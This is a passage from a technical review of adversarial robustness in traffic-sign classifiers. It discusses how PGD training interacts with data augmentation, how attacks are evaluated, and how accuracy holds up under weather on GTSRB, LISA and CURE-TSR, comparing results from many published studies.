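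The training/validation split should keep all images from a track together, which takes little work because the names of the GTSRB training files include a track number. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) describes a similar rule for its Slovenian sign dataset, where the random split keeps all images of one physical sign together. The split should also come before augmentation, or a rotated copy of a training image may end up among the validation images.

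The common split of GTSRB into 34,799 training and 4,410 validation images may already keep each track within one set. The validation set is the size of exactly 147 tracks of 30 images, though that doesn't prove the images were split by track.

The official test set shares no physical signs with the training set, so leakage does not affect it. An implausibly high score is still a reason to check which images a study tested on. The reported gains from LAMDA bring all four network designs to about 99.99% clean accuracy on GTSRB. That would be one or two errors on the official test images, while the best network on the benchmark's leaderboard makes about 37. The LAMDA paper describes its data as the standard split, so the reason for such high scores is unclear.

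### Attacks that miss a network's weaknesses

A weak attack makes a classifier look robust, as single-step FGSM did for the undefended GTSRB networks in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. Too few PGD steps can also distort the comparison between networks. Under a budget of 8, Wu and colleagues' ordinary LISA network scored 33.80% with seven attack steps and 24.65% with 20, while the network trained at a budget of 16 scored 87.63% and 86.76%. The seven-step attack overstated the ordinary network's accuracy by at least 9.15 points and the other's by at least 0.87. Because these errors differ, they do not cancel when the interaction is calculated. A tester should therefore add steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling for all four networks.

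More steps don't help if the gradient is misleading. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three causes: a defence can make the gradient wrong or nonexistent, make it random, or make it vanishingly small or extremely large. Augmentation used only in training causes none of these, because the finished network receives each image unaltered. The risk arises when the classifier also transforms its input in use, for example by rounding colours or randomly resizing the picture.

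Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 115, 116 and 117 all become 128. Because such small changes have no effect, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But lowering the value from 116 to 111 makes it round to 96, so a permitted change of 5 becomes a change of 32 in the network's input. An attacker can find such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

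Random transformations produce a different gradient each time. If raising a pixel increases the loss in 60% of random resizings and lowers it by the same amount in the other 40%, the gradient from a single resizing points the wrong way for that pixel 40% of the time. Averaging the gradients from 100 resizings reduces the chance of error to about 2%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore attacks defences that use random transformations with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients in this way. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose random defences now have to show that their results do not depend on hidden gradients.

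An attack can also be weak because it was computed against another network and targets that network's weaknesses. Aung and colleagues tested their defended classifier with such an attack. In the LAMDA experiments, the digital attacks target two fixed networks, and the researchers leave attacks on the defended networks to future work. If attacks were computed only against the network trained with neither method, the other three networks would look more robust than they are. Each network needs its own attack, recomputed after every training run.

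### Beyond two standard networks

Attack research on traffic signs has relied heavily on two networks from the sticker study, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Pavlitska and colleagues trained each network on both the LISA and GTSRB datasets, rather than only on its usual one. They did the same with CNN-STN, a third network common in sign research, and with five general-purpose designs such as ResNet18 and MobileNetv2. They found the three established sign networks more vulnerable overall than the general-purpose ones.

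The attack's success also depended on the training data. In the camera test with printed stop signs, the inconspicuous attack worked on LISA-CNN in 100% of frames when the network was trained on LISA, but in 1.71% when it was trained on GTSRB. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 52.01% and 2.71%. Results from one dataset may therefore not apply to the other, even with the same network.

The evidence on the general-purpose networks is weaker than the number of designs suggests. Pavlitska and colleagues tested them only digitally, with attacks on one stop sign and one speed limit sign. The camera test covered only the three established networks. Some GTSRB networks also misread the signs before any attack. Still, the differences are large enough that a four-network experiment on LISA-CNN alone would reveal little about other classifiers. Repeating it with a general-purpose network such as ResNet18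 would show whether the interaction depends on the design.

### Patches in realistic light

Digital tests can also make an attack look more dangerous than it would be on the road. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built the *REAP* benchmark from street photographs containing 14,651 signs. Their software fits a digital patch to each sign's angle and adjusts the patch's contrast and brightness to match the sign. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, each pair showing a sign with and without a printed patch.

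REAP tests detectors, so its figures do not translate directly into classifier accuracy. The table compares results for the realistic patches with results from a simpler test that pastes a patched drawing of a sign onto a background photograph. Each figure is the share of previously detected signs that a 10 by 10 inch patch causes the detector to miss or misclassify. Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO are detector designs.

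| Detector and training | Simple test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, ordinary | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarial | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, ordinary | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| DINO, adversarial | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The simple test overstated the attack's success in every case. It also understated the benefit of adversarial training for YOLOF, which lowered the attack's success by 15 points in the simple test and 26 in the realistic one. Lighting had more influence than geometry. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN.

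These success rates are low partly because the attacker had to use one patch design for every sign of the same class. When Hingun and colleagues computed a separate patch for each sign, success against the adversarially trained YOLOF rose from 17.7% to 28.2%. Patches borrowed from other detectors or from the simple test succeeded only 7.9% to 13.5% of the time, so a study that used only borrowed patches would have missed at least half of the successful attacks.

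Hingun and colleagues made this comparison partly to check for gradient masking. Without masking, an attack tailored to the defended network should work better than one made for another network, and it did. Oddly, the adversarially trained DINO sometimes detected signs better with a patch than without. They suspect it had overfitted to the training patches and call for more research before anyone fully trusts its apparent robustness.

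## When clean accuracy falls and when it does not

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy far more on some kinds of image than on others. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* compares ordinary training with PGD training on four image datasets, with a pixel budget of 8/255 and a 40-step test attack.

| Images | Original training images per class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
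|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 | 95.26% | 87.32% | 44.07% |
| House numbers | about 7,300 | 95.66% | 92.84% | 50.12% |
| Flowers | 72 | 93.91% | 92.64% | 69.85% |
| GTSRB signs | about 800 | 99.43% | 98.36% | 87.49% |

Clean accuracy falls by eight points on CIFAR-10 but only one on GTSRB. One point still matters for signs because ordinary training leaves so few errors. On GTSRB's 12,630 test images, the drop from 99.43% to 98.36% nearly triples the errors, from 72 to 207.

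### Three explanations for the loss

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that the loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) summarize the argument as a claim that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues' proof uses artificial data much like that of Tramèr and Boneh, with two classes, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature indicates the correct class with probability *p*. An attacker can't reverse it, but can make every weak feature look typical of the other class.

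Consider an attacked example of class A whose strong feature still points to A. It looks exactly like an unattacked example of class B whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that gets the second one right must get the first one wrong. If the share of errors on unattacked examples is *δ*, this gives

*robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)*

If a strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

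GTSRB evidently differs from that example. The formula allows a clean accuracy of 98.36% together with a robust accuracy of 87.49% only if the strong feature is right at least 98.2% of the time. The comparison is rough, since GTSRB has 43 classes and a stronger attack might lower the 87.49%. But road authorities fix a sign's outline and symbol in advance and choose them to be easy to tell apart, unlike the features of dogs and cats, so they could well be that reliable.

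The same paper gives some indirect evidence that ordinary sign classifiers already rely on fairly stable features. It uses importance maps, which score how much each input contributes to the network's answer, and an attack that tries to change the map without changing the answer. Under this attack, 68.74% of the 100 most important inputs stayed in the top 100 for the ordinary GTSRB network, compared with 40.25% for a CIFAR-10 network of the same design.

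The second explanation is a shortage of data. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2019 that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a single classifier could be both accurate and robust. With unlimited data, training would produce that classifier, but with limited data it produces a worse one. In their experiments, adding unlabelled images removed most of the drop in clean accuracy.

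Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, analyse a simple case with two classes that form overlapping clouds of points. A single labelled example can be enough for good clean accuracy. Closing the gap between clean and robust performance takes additional unlabelled examples, and the number needed grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 55 for a sign image with 3,072 inputs, but it does not predict how many photographs a real classifier needs.

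CIFAR-10 has six times as many original images per class as GTSRB but loses seven times as much accuracy. Either a shortage of data matters little, or augmentation made up for it. The paper lists rotations, shifts and projections that expanded the training data for GTSRB and the flowers, the two collections with the smallest losses, and lists none for the other two. The flowers are weak evidence either way, because their test set has only 136 images and the loss amounts to about two of them.

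Augmentation is likely to make up for a shortage of training data better on signs than on photographs of animals. The 34,799 GTSRB training images show only about 1,160 physical signs, or 27 per class, but all the signs in a class share one official design. Their images differ mostly in light, distance, angle, wear and background, and simulated driving conditions imitate the first three fairly well. Photographs of dogs also differ by breed, which rotating an image cannot reproduce.

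Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues offered a third explanation in 2020. They measured the distance between the closest images of different classes in several collections, including CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and found that it was generally more than twice the usual pixel budget. A classifier that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist for those images. On this view, clean accuracy falls because training fits the images poorly or in a way that does not carry over to new ones.

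This explanation suits clear pictures of signs best. A black symbol can differ from its white background by 200 grey levels, so a change of 8 in either direction can't hide it. A comparison of two networks is also consistent with the explanation. The GTSRB network in the table is a WideResNet, which has many channels per layer, while Chen and colleagues used a much narrower network with the same kind of augmentation and the same budget. After PGD training, the wide network was 0.8 points more accurate on clean images and 4.3 points more accurate under attack, as one would expect if the narrow network had fitted the signs poorly.

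A shortage of data is still possible, because the wide network also lost a point of clean accuracy. Accuracy on attacked training images would help separate the two explanations, but the GTSRB figures cover only test images. A network that fails on attacked training signs has fitted them poorly, while one that succeeds on them but fails on new signs needed more or better data.

### When two signs fall within the same budget

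The third explanation assumes that the classes stay separable, but augmentation can make them inseparable. Suppose two signs in the same position, against the same background, differ by at most 40 grey levels at any pixel. An attack with a budget of 8 levels can move each image that far towards the other, which leaves a gap of 24 where they differ most. If augmentation first darkens both images to a quarter of their brightness, they differ by at most 10 levels, which is less than twice the budget. The image halfway between them is then at most 5 levels from each, so an attacker can reach it from either sign.

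The classifier has to give this halfway image one label, and that label is wrong for at least one of the signs. A bigger network or more data cannot help. If *D* is the largest difference between the two signs at any pixel and *c* is the share of the brightness that remains, a classifier can be right on both under attack only if

*c · D > 2ε*

For a difference of 40 and a budget of 8, *c* has to stay above 0.4.

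Such pairs can also lower accuracy on unattacked signs. If training presents the halfway image equally often with each label, the lowest possible average loss is 0.69, which the network reaches by giving each label a probability of 50%. The network uses the same weights to classify ordinary dim signs, so learning to split its prediction on the halfway image may lower its confidence on those signs too.

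In good light, two signs usually differ by much more than 40. If they differ by 200, the program could darken them to a tenth of their brightness before adversarial perturbations could make them indistinguishable. But a fixed darkening range that is harmless for most of GTSRB can be too strong for photographs that are already dim or show faded signs.

Blur has the same effect on speed-limit digits. A "3" becomes an "8" when two short strokes close its left side, so at 32 by 32 pixels a "30" and an "80" may differ in only a few pixels. The program averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels to imitate a sign about 75 metres away. If each stroke covers two pixels in a different block, and black and white differ by 200 levels, averaging reduces the difference between the signs to 200 · 2/16, or 25 levels. That is more than 16, twice the perturbation budget of 8, so a classifier could still resist perturbations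 within that budget on both signs. Halving the brightness as well reduces the difference to 12.5 levels, and then no classifier can resist them on both.

Darkening alone would have left a difference of 100, and blur alone a difference of 25. The problem appears only when the program applies both to one image, so checking each alteration separately would miss it.

The collision arises when the training loop augments first and then attacks at full strength. This order worked better for Rebuffi and colleagues on CIFAR-10. If the program darkens the signs after the attack, as it also does with EOT, the darkening shrinks the attack in the first example from 8 to 2. The signs still differ by 10, so they remain separable.

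Real training photographs rarely match, because their backgrounds differ. Two dim, blurred signs may look almost identical, but a tree behind one and a wall behind the other keep the full images far apart. Distances between whole images, like those that Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured, can therefore make signs look more separable than they are. A network could classify both training images correctly by memorizing the backgrounds, but that would not help it classify a new sign.

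Preprocessing can also hide the problem. Chen and colleagues normalized the brightness of their GTSRB images, and their description suggests they did this before the attack. If so, dim signs had already regained some contrast when PGD ran, which may be one reason adversarial training reduced clean accuracy so little. An attacker who alters the raw image has an advantage against this setup, because normalization then amplifies the perturbation along with the sign's contrast.

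### Mirrored and rotated arrows

Some augmentations change the meaning of a sign even without an attack. Eight of the 43 GTSRB classes form four mirrored pairs: turn left and turn right, keep left and keep right, straight or left and straight or right, and bends to the left and to the right. If half of the training images are mirrored but keep their labels, half of the "keep right" images show an arrow to the left. Each arrow then appears equally often with both labels, so the network can't exceed 50% accuracy on these classes. If all classes were equally common, that alone would lower clean accuracy by about nine points.

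A mirrored "keep left" photograph is mislabeled unless the program changes its label to "keep right". With the labels swapped, every photograph of one sign also supplies a training example of the other. Signs that look the same in a mirror, such as "no entry", keep their label. A mirrored speed limit sign is not a real sign, so the program should not mirror those images.

Shua and colleagues avoided the issue in their synthetic signs by mirroring the photographs of road scenes before inserting the symbols. This made the backgrounds more varied while every symbol kept its direction.

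Large rotations cause a similar problem. The arrows on "keep right" and "keep left" signs point diagonally downwards, 90 degrees apart. Rotating each by 45 degrees towards the other makes both point straight down. Rotating each by only 30 degrees leaves them 30 degrees apart, but adding a strong shear could remove much of that difference.

### Why augmentation can raise accuracy on ordinary signs

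GTSRB's unaltered test images already include small, blurred and poorly lit signs, so training on simulated blur and dim light also helps prepare a classifier for the ordinary test.

If a tenth of the test images are blurred, and a network classifies 99.5% of the sharp images and 90% of the blurred ones correctly, its clean accuracy is 98.55%. If augmentation lowers accuracy on sharp images to 99.3% but raises it on blurred ones to 96%, clean accuracy rises to 98.97%. Adversarial training does not improve clean accuracy in this direct way, because cameras do not produce PGD perturbations and the clean test set therefore contains none.

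Augmentation can also balance the number of training images per class. The rarest GTSRB classes have roughly 200 training images each, so Chen and colleagues' balanced training set contains about 50 versions of each original in those classes. The gain depends on how much the versions vary, because slightly rotated copies of one dirty sign all show the same dirt.

### German sign studies that use both methods

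The two studies that combined augmentation with PGD training on GTSRB were mainly about making importance maps, or attributions, more stable, so each also tested training methods designed for that. The table gives all the results under a 40-step attack with a budget of 8.

| Network | Training on augmented images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ResNet | Ordinary | 98.57% | 21.05% |
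| Narrow ResNet | PGD | 97.59% | 83.24% |
| Narrow ResNet | IG-NORM | 97.02% | 75.24% |
| Narrow ResNet | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68% | 77.12% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 99.43% | 19.9% |
| WideResNet | PGD | 98.36% | 87.49% |
| WideResNet | ART | 98.47% | 84.66% |

Chen and colleagues' IG-NORM method penalizes changes in the importance map between an image and its altered version. IG-SUM-NORM adds this penalty to adversarial training. Both methods were less accurate than plain PGD training on clean and attacked signs. The penalty was still large when training stopped, so Chen and colleagues suspect that the optimization had not worked well. Better optimization might therefore reduce the loss of accuracy.

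ART trains the classifier to produce importance maps that resemble the input image. It classified about 14 more of the 12,630 clean test images correctly than PGD training did, but got about 357 more wrong under attack. PGD training is therefore the better choice for anyone who mainly wants protection.

In both studies, PGD training on augmented signs lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Every network in the table was trained with augmentation, so the effect of augmentation on this drop remains unknown.

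The newest GTSRB study to use both adversarial training and data augmentation is *Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion* by Devgan, Singh and colleagues (2026). Their network, HACTNet, combines convolutional layers with a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. They trained it on 64 by 64 pixel images of signs, using rotation, scaling, brightness and contrast changes, noise, hidden patches and adversarial examples from single-step FGSM. They mirrored images only where the sign's meaning allowed it.

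HACTNet's clean accuracy averaged 99.43% over five runs, each with a random fifth of the data set aside for validation. If Devgan and colleagues measured accuracy on those images, the training data probably included neighbouring frames of the same physical signs, which would make the figure too high.

Under PGD, HACTNet scored 88.1% at a budget of 2/255, 74.3% at 4/255 and 52.8% at 8/255. The score at 8/255 is at least 30 points below those of the PGD-trained networks in the table, although the comparison is inexact because image sizes and attack settings differ. Adding some FGSM images to the training data seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly, but it protects the network much less than attacking every training image with PGD.

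ResNet-50, a standard design, scored 41.9% at 8/255 in the same test, twice the robust accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks in the two attribution studies. Devgan and colleagues say they trained all the compared networks the same way, so ResNet-50 was probably also trained on the FGSM images. If so, HACTNet's 11-point lead would be due to its design and not the adversarial training.

Devgan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full version scored 94.3%, the version without hidden patches 91.8% and the version without FGSM images 90.7%. FGSM images therefore appeared to raise accuracy by 3.6 points, although adversarial training usually lowers it. But the full version's score is five points below the 99.43% reported elsewhere in the paper, with no explanation. It also has 2.0 million parameters instead of 7.9 million, so this test may have used a smaller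 network.

These three networks make up most of the four-network experiment, with hidden patches as the augmentation. The study trained one network with both methods, one with patches alone and one with FGSM alone, but none with neither. The interaction would be 94.3 − 90.7 − 91.8 plus the missing network's accuracy, so it would be positive if that network scored above 88.2% and negative if it scored below. Training that network would settle the sign of the interaction for clean accuracy, but not for robust accuracy, which the study doesn't report for any of the reduced versions.

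### Redesigning the signs

Shua and colleagues changed the signs instead of the training method. They first tried five alternative drawings of the symbol on each of their seven synthetic signs, trained networks adversarially on each version and kept the drawing that gave the highest robust accuracy. They then adjusted the colours by gradient steps, as in PGD, but in the direction that lowers the loss on attacked images. They trained the network at the same time so that it didn't settle on the starting colours.

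The table gives results for the digital attack, with a budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack in the test. Every network had adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy, original signs | Clean accuracy, new signs | Robust accuracy, original signs | Robust accuracy, new signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.84% | 93.47% | 49.25% | 74.43% |
| MobileNet | 77.29% | 89.33% | 28.09% | 60.58% |
| VGG | 87.98% | 93.34% | 48.55% | 73.88% |

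Clean and robust accuracy both rose for all three designs. The gain remained when Shua and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the finished signs, so it came from the signs rather than the unusual training method.

Colour mattered more than shape. Optimizing the signs' colours as well as their drawings raised robust accuracy by more than 20 points over new drawings alone. Giving the new drawings random colours, or giving each sign a different strong colour such as pure red or pure blue, did worse than keeping the usual colours.

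The redesign probably helped because colour gave the networks a strong feature that was easy to learn. Colour fills the whole symbol and survives blur, while the thin strokes that distinguish two black symbols do not. A shortage of data can't easily explain the result, because the number of images stayed the same. Pixel distance alone doesn't explain it either, since black symbols on white already differ by far more than 16 levels. The result does not prove that adversarial training no longer lowers clean accuracy, because Shua and colleagues report no ordinarily trained network on the new signs for comparison.

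People found the redesigned signs slightly harder to read, averaging 90% accuracy in an online test with 108 participants, compared with 94% for the original signs. Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for real roads, and they leave colour blindness to later work. Replacing a country's signs would also take years, so for now the result is more useful as evidence about why accuracy falls than as a remedy.

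### Milder conditions and fewer attacked images

The separation condition suggests that the simplest remedy is to limit how far augmentation can darken or blur a sign before PGD attacks it. The program could measure the contrast between symbol and background after augmentation and choose new random settings if the contrast is too low. It could also lower the attack's pixel budget for that image. Sehwag and colleagues raised clean accuracy on photographs with a mix of 24 random conditions, so varied augmentation is not necessarily harmful.

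Using a smaller budget for every image can also limit the loss of clean accuracy, but less selectively. Wu and colleagues' small LISA network lost almost no clean accuracy at budgets up to 8 and a third of it at 32. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that the best budget depends on the size of the network. When they raised the budget from 1 to 4, clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.1% in their smallest network and rose from 85.0% to 85.2% in their largest. Many sign classifiers are small, so they may need smaller budgets if clean accuracy matters most.

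Attacking only some of the training images also reduces the loss of clean accuracy. One of Xie and colleagues' medium-sized networks scored 81.7% on unattacked photographs with ordinary training and 78.2% when every training image was attacked with a budget of 4. It scored roughly 81.3% when trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and about 81.5% when trained first on attacked images and then on clean ones. However, a network that finishes on clean images may well lose some of its protection against attacks.

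### Separate normalization for attacked images

Xie and colleagues think that much of the remaining loss in clean accuracy comes from batch normalization, which many networks use to subtract a batch's average from their internal values and divide by the standard deviation. Attacked images produce different averages from clean ones. Suppose one internal value has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 on attacked ones. On an even mix, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. A value of 3 from a clean image should become 1, but it becomes 0 when normalized with the average and standard deviation of the mix.

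Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of these figures and shares all the other weights. In each step, the program

1. attacks a clean batch, using the normalization for attacked images;
2. runs the clean batch through the network with the clean normalization and the attacked batch with the other;
3. adds the two losses and updates the weights.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 76.7% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Conventional adversarial training lowered this by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. For the larger ResNet-152, conventional adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.8.

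Xie and colleagues report that AdvProp improves accuracy on unattacked images, including distorted ones. It is not a defence in the usual sense, and their results do not show how well the classifier resists PGD. The finished classifier keeps only the clean normalization, because it cannot detect whether someone has tampered with an image. A sign classifier trained with AdvProp therefore needs a test of robust accuracy with the clean normalization in place.

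In the same study, Xie and colleagues compared the clean accuracy of networks of eight sizes, each trained in four ways: with basic preprocessing alone, with AutoAugment, with AdvProp, and with both. However, they used photographs rather than traffic signs.

| Network | Neither | AutoAugment alone | AdvProp alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (smallest) | 76.8% | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
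| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.0% | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (largest) | 84.0% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −0.2 |

The interaction between adversarial training and data augmentation was negative for seven of the eight network sizes and zero for the other. Each value is small enough to be due to chance, but the consistent pattern suggests that the two methods provide some of the same benefit. With both methods, every network except the smallest still matched or beat its result with the better method alone, or came within a tenth of a point of it.

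Adding AdvProp to AutoAugment slightly harmed the smallest network. Xie and colleagues reduced the problem by using a third set of normalization statistics for augmented images and a suitable perturbation budget, which raised that network's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%. A sign classifier could likewise keep separate statistics for plain signs, blurred or darkened signs, and attacked signs. It would then need a rule for choosing between them on the road, where dim and blurred signs are not labelled as such.

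### Recent methods

Wang and colleagues studied which training images cause the drop in clean accuracy. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and identified the boundary images, which the network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the training attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing it on all the other images severely weakened robustness.

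Researchers disagree about how to treat boundary images. Some earlier methods give them more weight, on the grounds that they determine where the boundary between classes lies, while others use weaker attacks on them. Wang and colleagues' experiment favours weaker attacks. This approach also fits the separation example, because strongly darkened and blurred signs are likely to be boundary images, and withstanding a full-strength attack on them may be impossible.

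Applying this to traffic signs carries a risk. Wang and colleagues tested on ordinary photographs, where losing protection on a few difficult images barely changes the average. If most boundary images in the sign training set are dark, training on gentler attacks for those images could leave the classifier unprotected at dusk, and testing robust accuracy on daylight signs would not reveal the problem.

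Their full method also uses augmentation directly. It takes two augmented versions of an image, *x₁* and *x₂*, attacks both to get *x₁′* and *x₂′*, and blends the results. The added loss is

*L( f(λ · x₁′ + (1 − λ) · x₂′), λ · f(x₁) + (1 − λ) · f(x₂) )*

If the network gives "stop" a probability of 90% for one unattacked version and 70% for the other, an equal blend of the attacked versions should get 80%. The aim is for the network's certainty to change gradually between versions instead of being the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues report that this method balances clean and robust accuracy better than 14 related methods on three collections of photographs. On signs, the two versions would need to be closely aligned, since blending a tilted "30" with an upright one could blur the digits.

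One comparison on signs supports combining the methods more carefully. Shua and colleagues mainly trained with SCORE, but they also tried DAJAT, the method from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, which attacks both simply and heavily augmented versions of each image. On the original seven signs, DAJAT scored 89.80% clean and 52.67% under AutoAttack, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher than SCORE. The two methods differ in more than augmentation, so the gain may have other causes, but the result shows that a method built around strong augmentation can improve both accuracies on sign images.

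## Accuracy in snow, rain and darkness and on damaged signs

High clean accuracy on GTSRB's daytime photographs is weak evidence of accuracy in snow or darkness. CURE-TSR allows a more direct test. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used its snow and rain images to compare ordinary training, PGD training, AugMix and learned variation models.

### Snow and rain on CURE-TSR

The researchers trained a small network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on 19,610 unaltered images. They tested it on 3,334 images at each severity and averaged the results over five runs. Every method except ordinary training paired each unaltered image with an altered copy and added the two losses. The copy came from a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, from AugMix, or from a variation model trained to add snow or rain. The researchers did not train any network on both pixel attacks and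 simulated weather, so the study compares the two methods but does not test their combination.

The table gives accuracy in the heaviest rain. The last five rows use the learned rain model.

| Training | Severity of the learned rain | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 57.9% |
| PGD | none | 54.0% |
| AugMix | none | 29.7% |
| Random draws | 5 | 59.2% |
| Worst-of-10 | 5 | 59.5% |
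| Gradient search | 5 | 62.8% |
| Random draws | 2 | 66.1% |
| Gradient search | 2 | 70.2% |

In the heaviest rain, PGD training lowered accuracy by about four points. Training with learned rain at severity 5 raised accuracy by 1.3 points with random draws and 4.9 with gradient search. Surprisingly, training with milder learned rain, at severity 2, raised it more, by 8.2 points with random draws and 12.3 with gradient search. Perhaps the severe rain hides so much of a 32 by 32 pixel sign that the network can learn little from it. That would fit Li and Spratling's finding that harder augmentation helps only up to a point, but nobody has tested this explanation on these images.

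Snow gave the opposite result, with worst-of-10 training on severe snow beating the same training on mild snow by two to three points in the heaviest snow. Training with severe learned snow scored 76.1% with random draws, 76.2% with worst-of-10 and 75.8% with gradient search. Ordinary and PGD training scored below 70%, and AugMix scored about 55%. The choice of method hardly mattered in light snow. At severity 2, PGD training scored 96.6%, and a hybrid that started its gradient search from the worst of ten draws scored 97.2%.

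Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran four significance tests comparing random draws with gradient search at severity 5, and only the test for accuracy in rain found a difference. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as that between 66.1% and 70.2% would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. This narrowly misses the 1.25% threshold that results from applying the usual correction for four tests to the 5% threshold. In snow, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −1.3 to 1.9 points, so any advantage for either method is probably small.

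AugMix's score of 29.7% is doubtful because it is 28 points below ordinary training and the test left out the method's consistency loss. AugMix also did worse than chance in a 50-class test by Robey and colleagues, where it classified 0.56% of brightened photographs correctly and guessing would give about 2%. Both results may reflect how the researchers set up the method more than the method itself.

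### Confidence and cost

A classifier that fails in heavy rain does less harm if its confidence also falls, because the car can ignore the answer. Expected calibration error measures how well confidence matches accuracy. The tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If a classifier is 90% confident on each of 100 signs and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

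In the heaviest rain, the calibration error was above 30% for ordinary and PGD training and 54.6% for AugMix. It was 20.6% for gradient search with severe learned rain and slightly higher for random draws. If the AugMix network was overconfident in every group, its confidence averaged about 84%, but it classified 30% of the signs correctly. A rule that discards low-confidence answers, like the one in Sitawarin and colleagues' sign-reading system, would accept most of those errors.

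Training with random draws took longer than PGD training, even though PGD attacked each image ten times. The classifier is so small that one pass through the variation model takes more time than the whole pixel attack. Random draws were still the fastest way to use the variation model, and in most tests they did nearly as well as gradient search.

### Extra weather images

The variation models in the 2026 comparison learned from images of snow and rain, while the ordinary, PGD and AugMix networks were trained only on clear images. Some of the advantage of training with learned snow and rain may therefore come from the extra data rather than a better training method.

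Robey and colleagues reduced this advantage in an earlier CURE-TSR test. They trained the ordinary and PGD networks on labelled images at severity 2 as well as the clear ones. The variation model learned from unlabelled images at the same severity, and its classifier trained on labelled clear images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports a similar test in which all the networks trained on the same labelled images, at severities 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy at severity 5 in both tests, with worst-of-10 selection for the learned variation.

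| Condition | Ordinary, 2020 | PGD, 2020 | Learned, 2020 | Ordinary, 2024 | PGD, 2024 | Learned, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 52.8% | 56.1% | 68.4% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% | 51.2% | 51.1% | 60.4% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% | 80.6% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 81.6% |

In the 2024 test, which is the fairer one, learned variation still added about 16 points in snow, 9 in haze and 11 under loss of colour, so its benefit does not come only from extra images. In rain, however, it added only about one point over ordinary training. A few thousand labelled photographs of light rain might therefore help as much as a learned rain model.

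The PGD networks in the table are the closest published approach to combined training in bad weather, because they were trained on attacked images that already showed mild snow, haze or rain. Their results were inconsistent. Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowered accuracy under loss of colour by 13.9 points in one test and raised it by 4.8 in the other. In rain, it lowered accuracy by 6.4 points in the first test and raised it by 0.9 in the second. Snow was the only condition in which it helped in both tests, by 0.9 and 3.3 points.

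The two tests must differ in more than the severity of the labelled images, because the ordinary network scored 13.5 points lower in heavy rain in the 2020 test even though its training images showed heavier rain. The PGD budget is also unusually large. Robey's thesis gives it as 0.3, which is about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and more than twice the largest budget that Wu and colleagues tried. These results are therefore weak evidence about PGD training at 8/255, and weaker evidence about smaller budgets.

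Robey and colleagues also used variation models learned from other datasets. Random draws from a snow model learned on CURE-TSR itself raised accuracy on snowy signs from 52.0% to 74.5%. Draws from a snow model learned on general photographs raised it to 62.2%, slightly less than half the gain, which is still useful for a country with few photographs of its signs in snow.

### Dark and bright signs

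In the GTSRB experiments, Robey took the ten largest classes, trained on dark images and tested on bright ones. Robey calls these night and day in the thesis, but on GTSRB "night" can only mean underexposed or shaded. The variation model learned from unlabelled dark and bright training images, while the ordinary and PGD networks trained on dark images alone.

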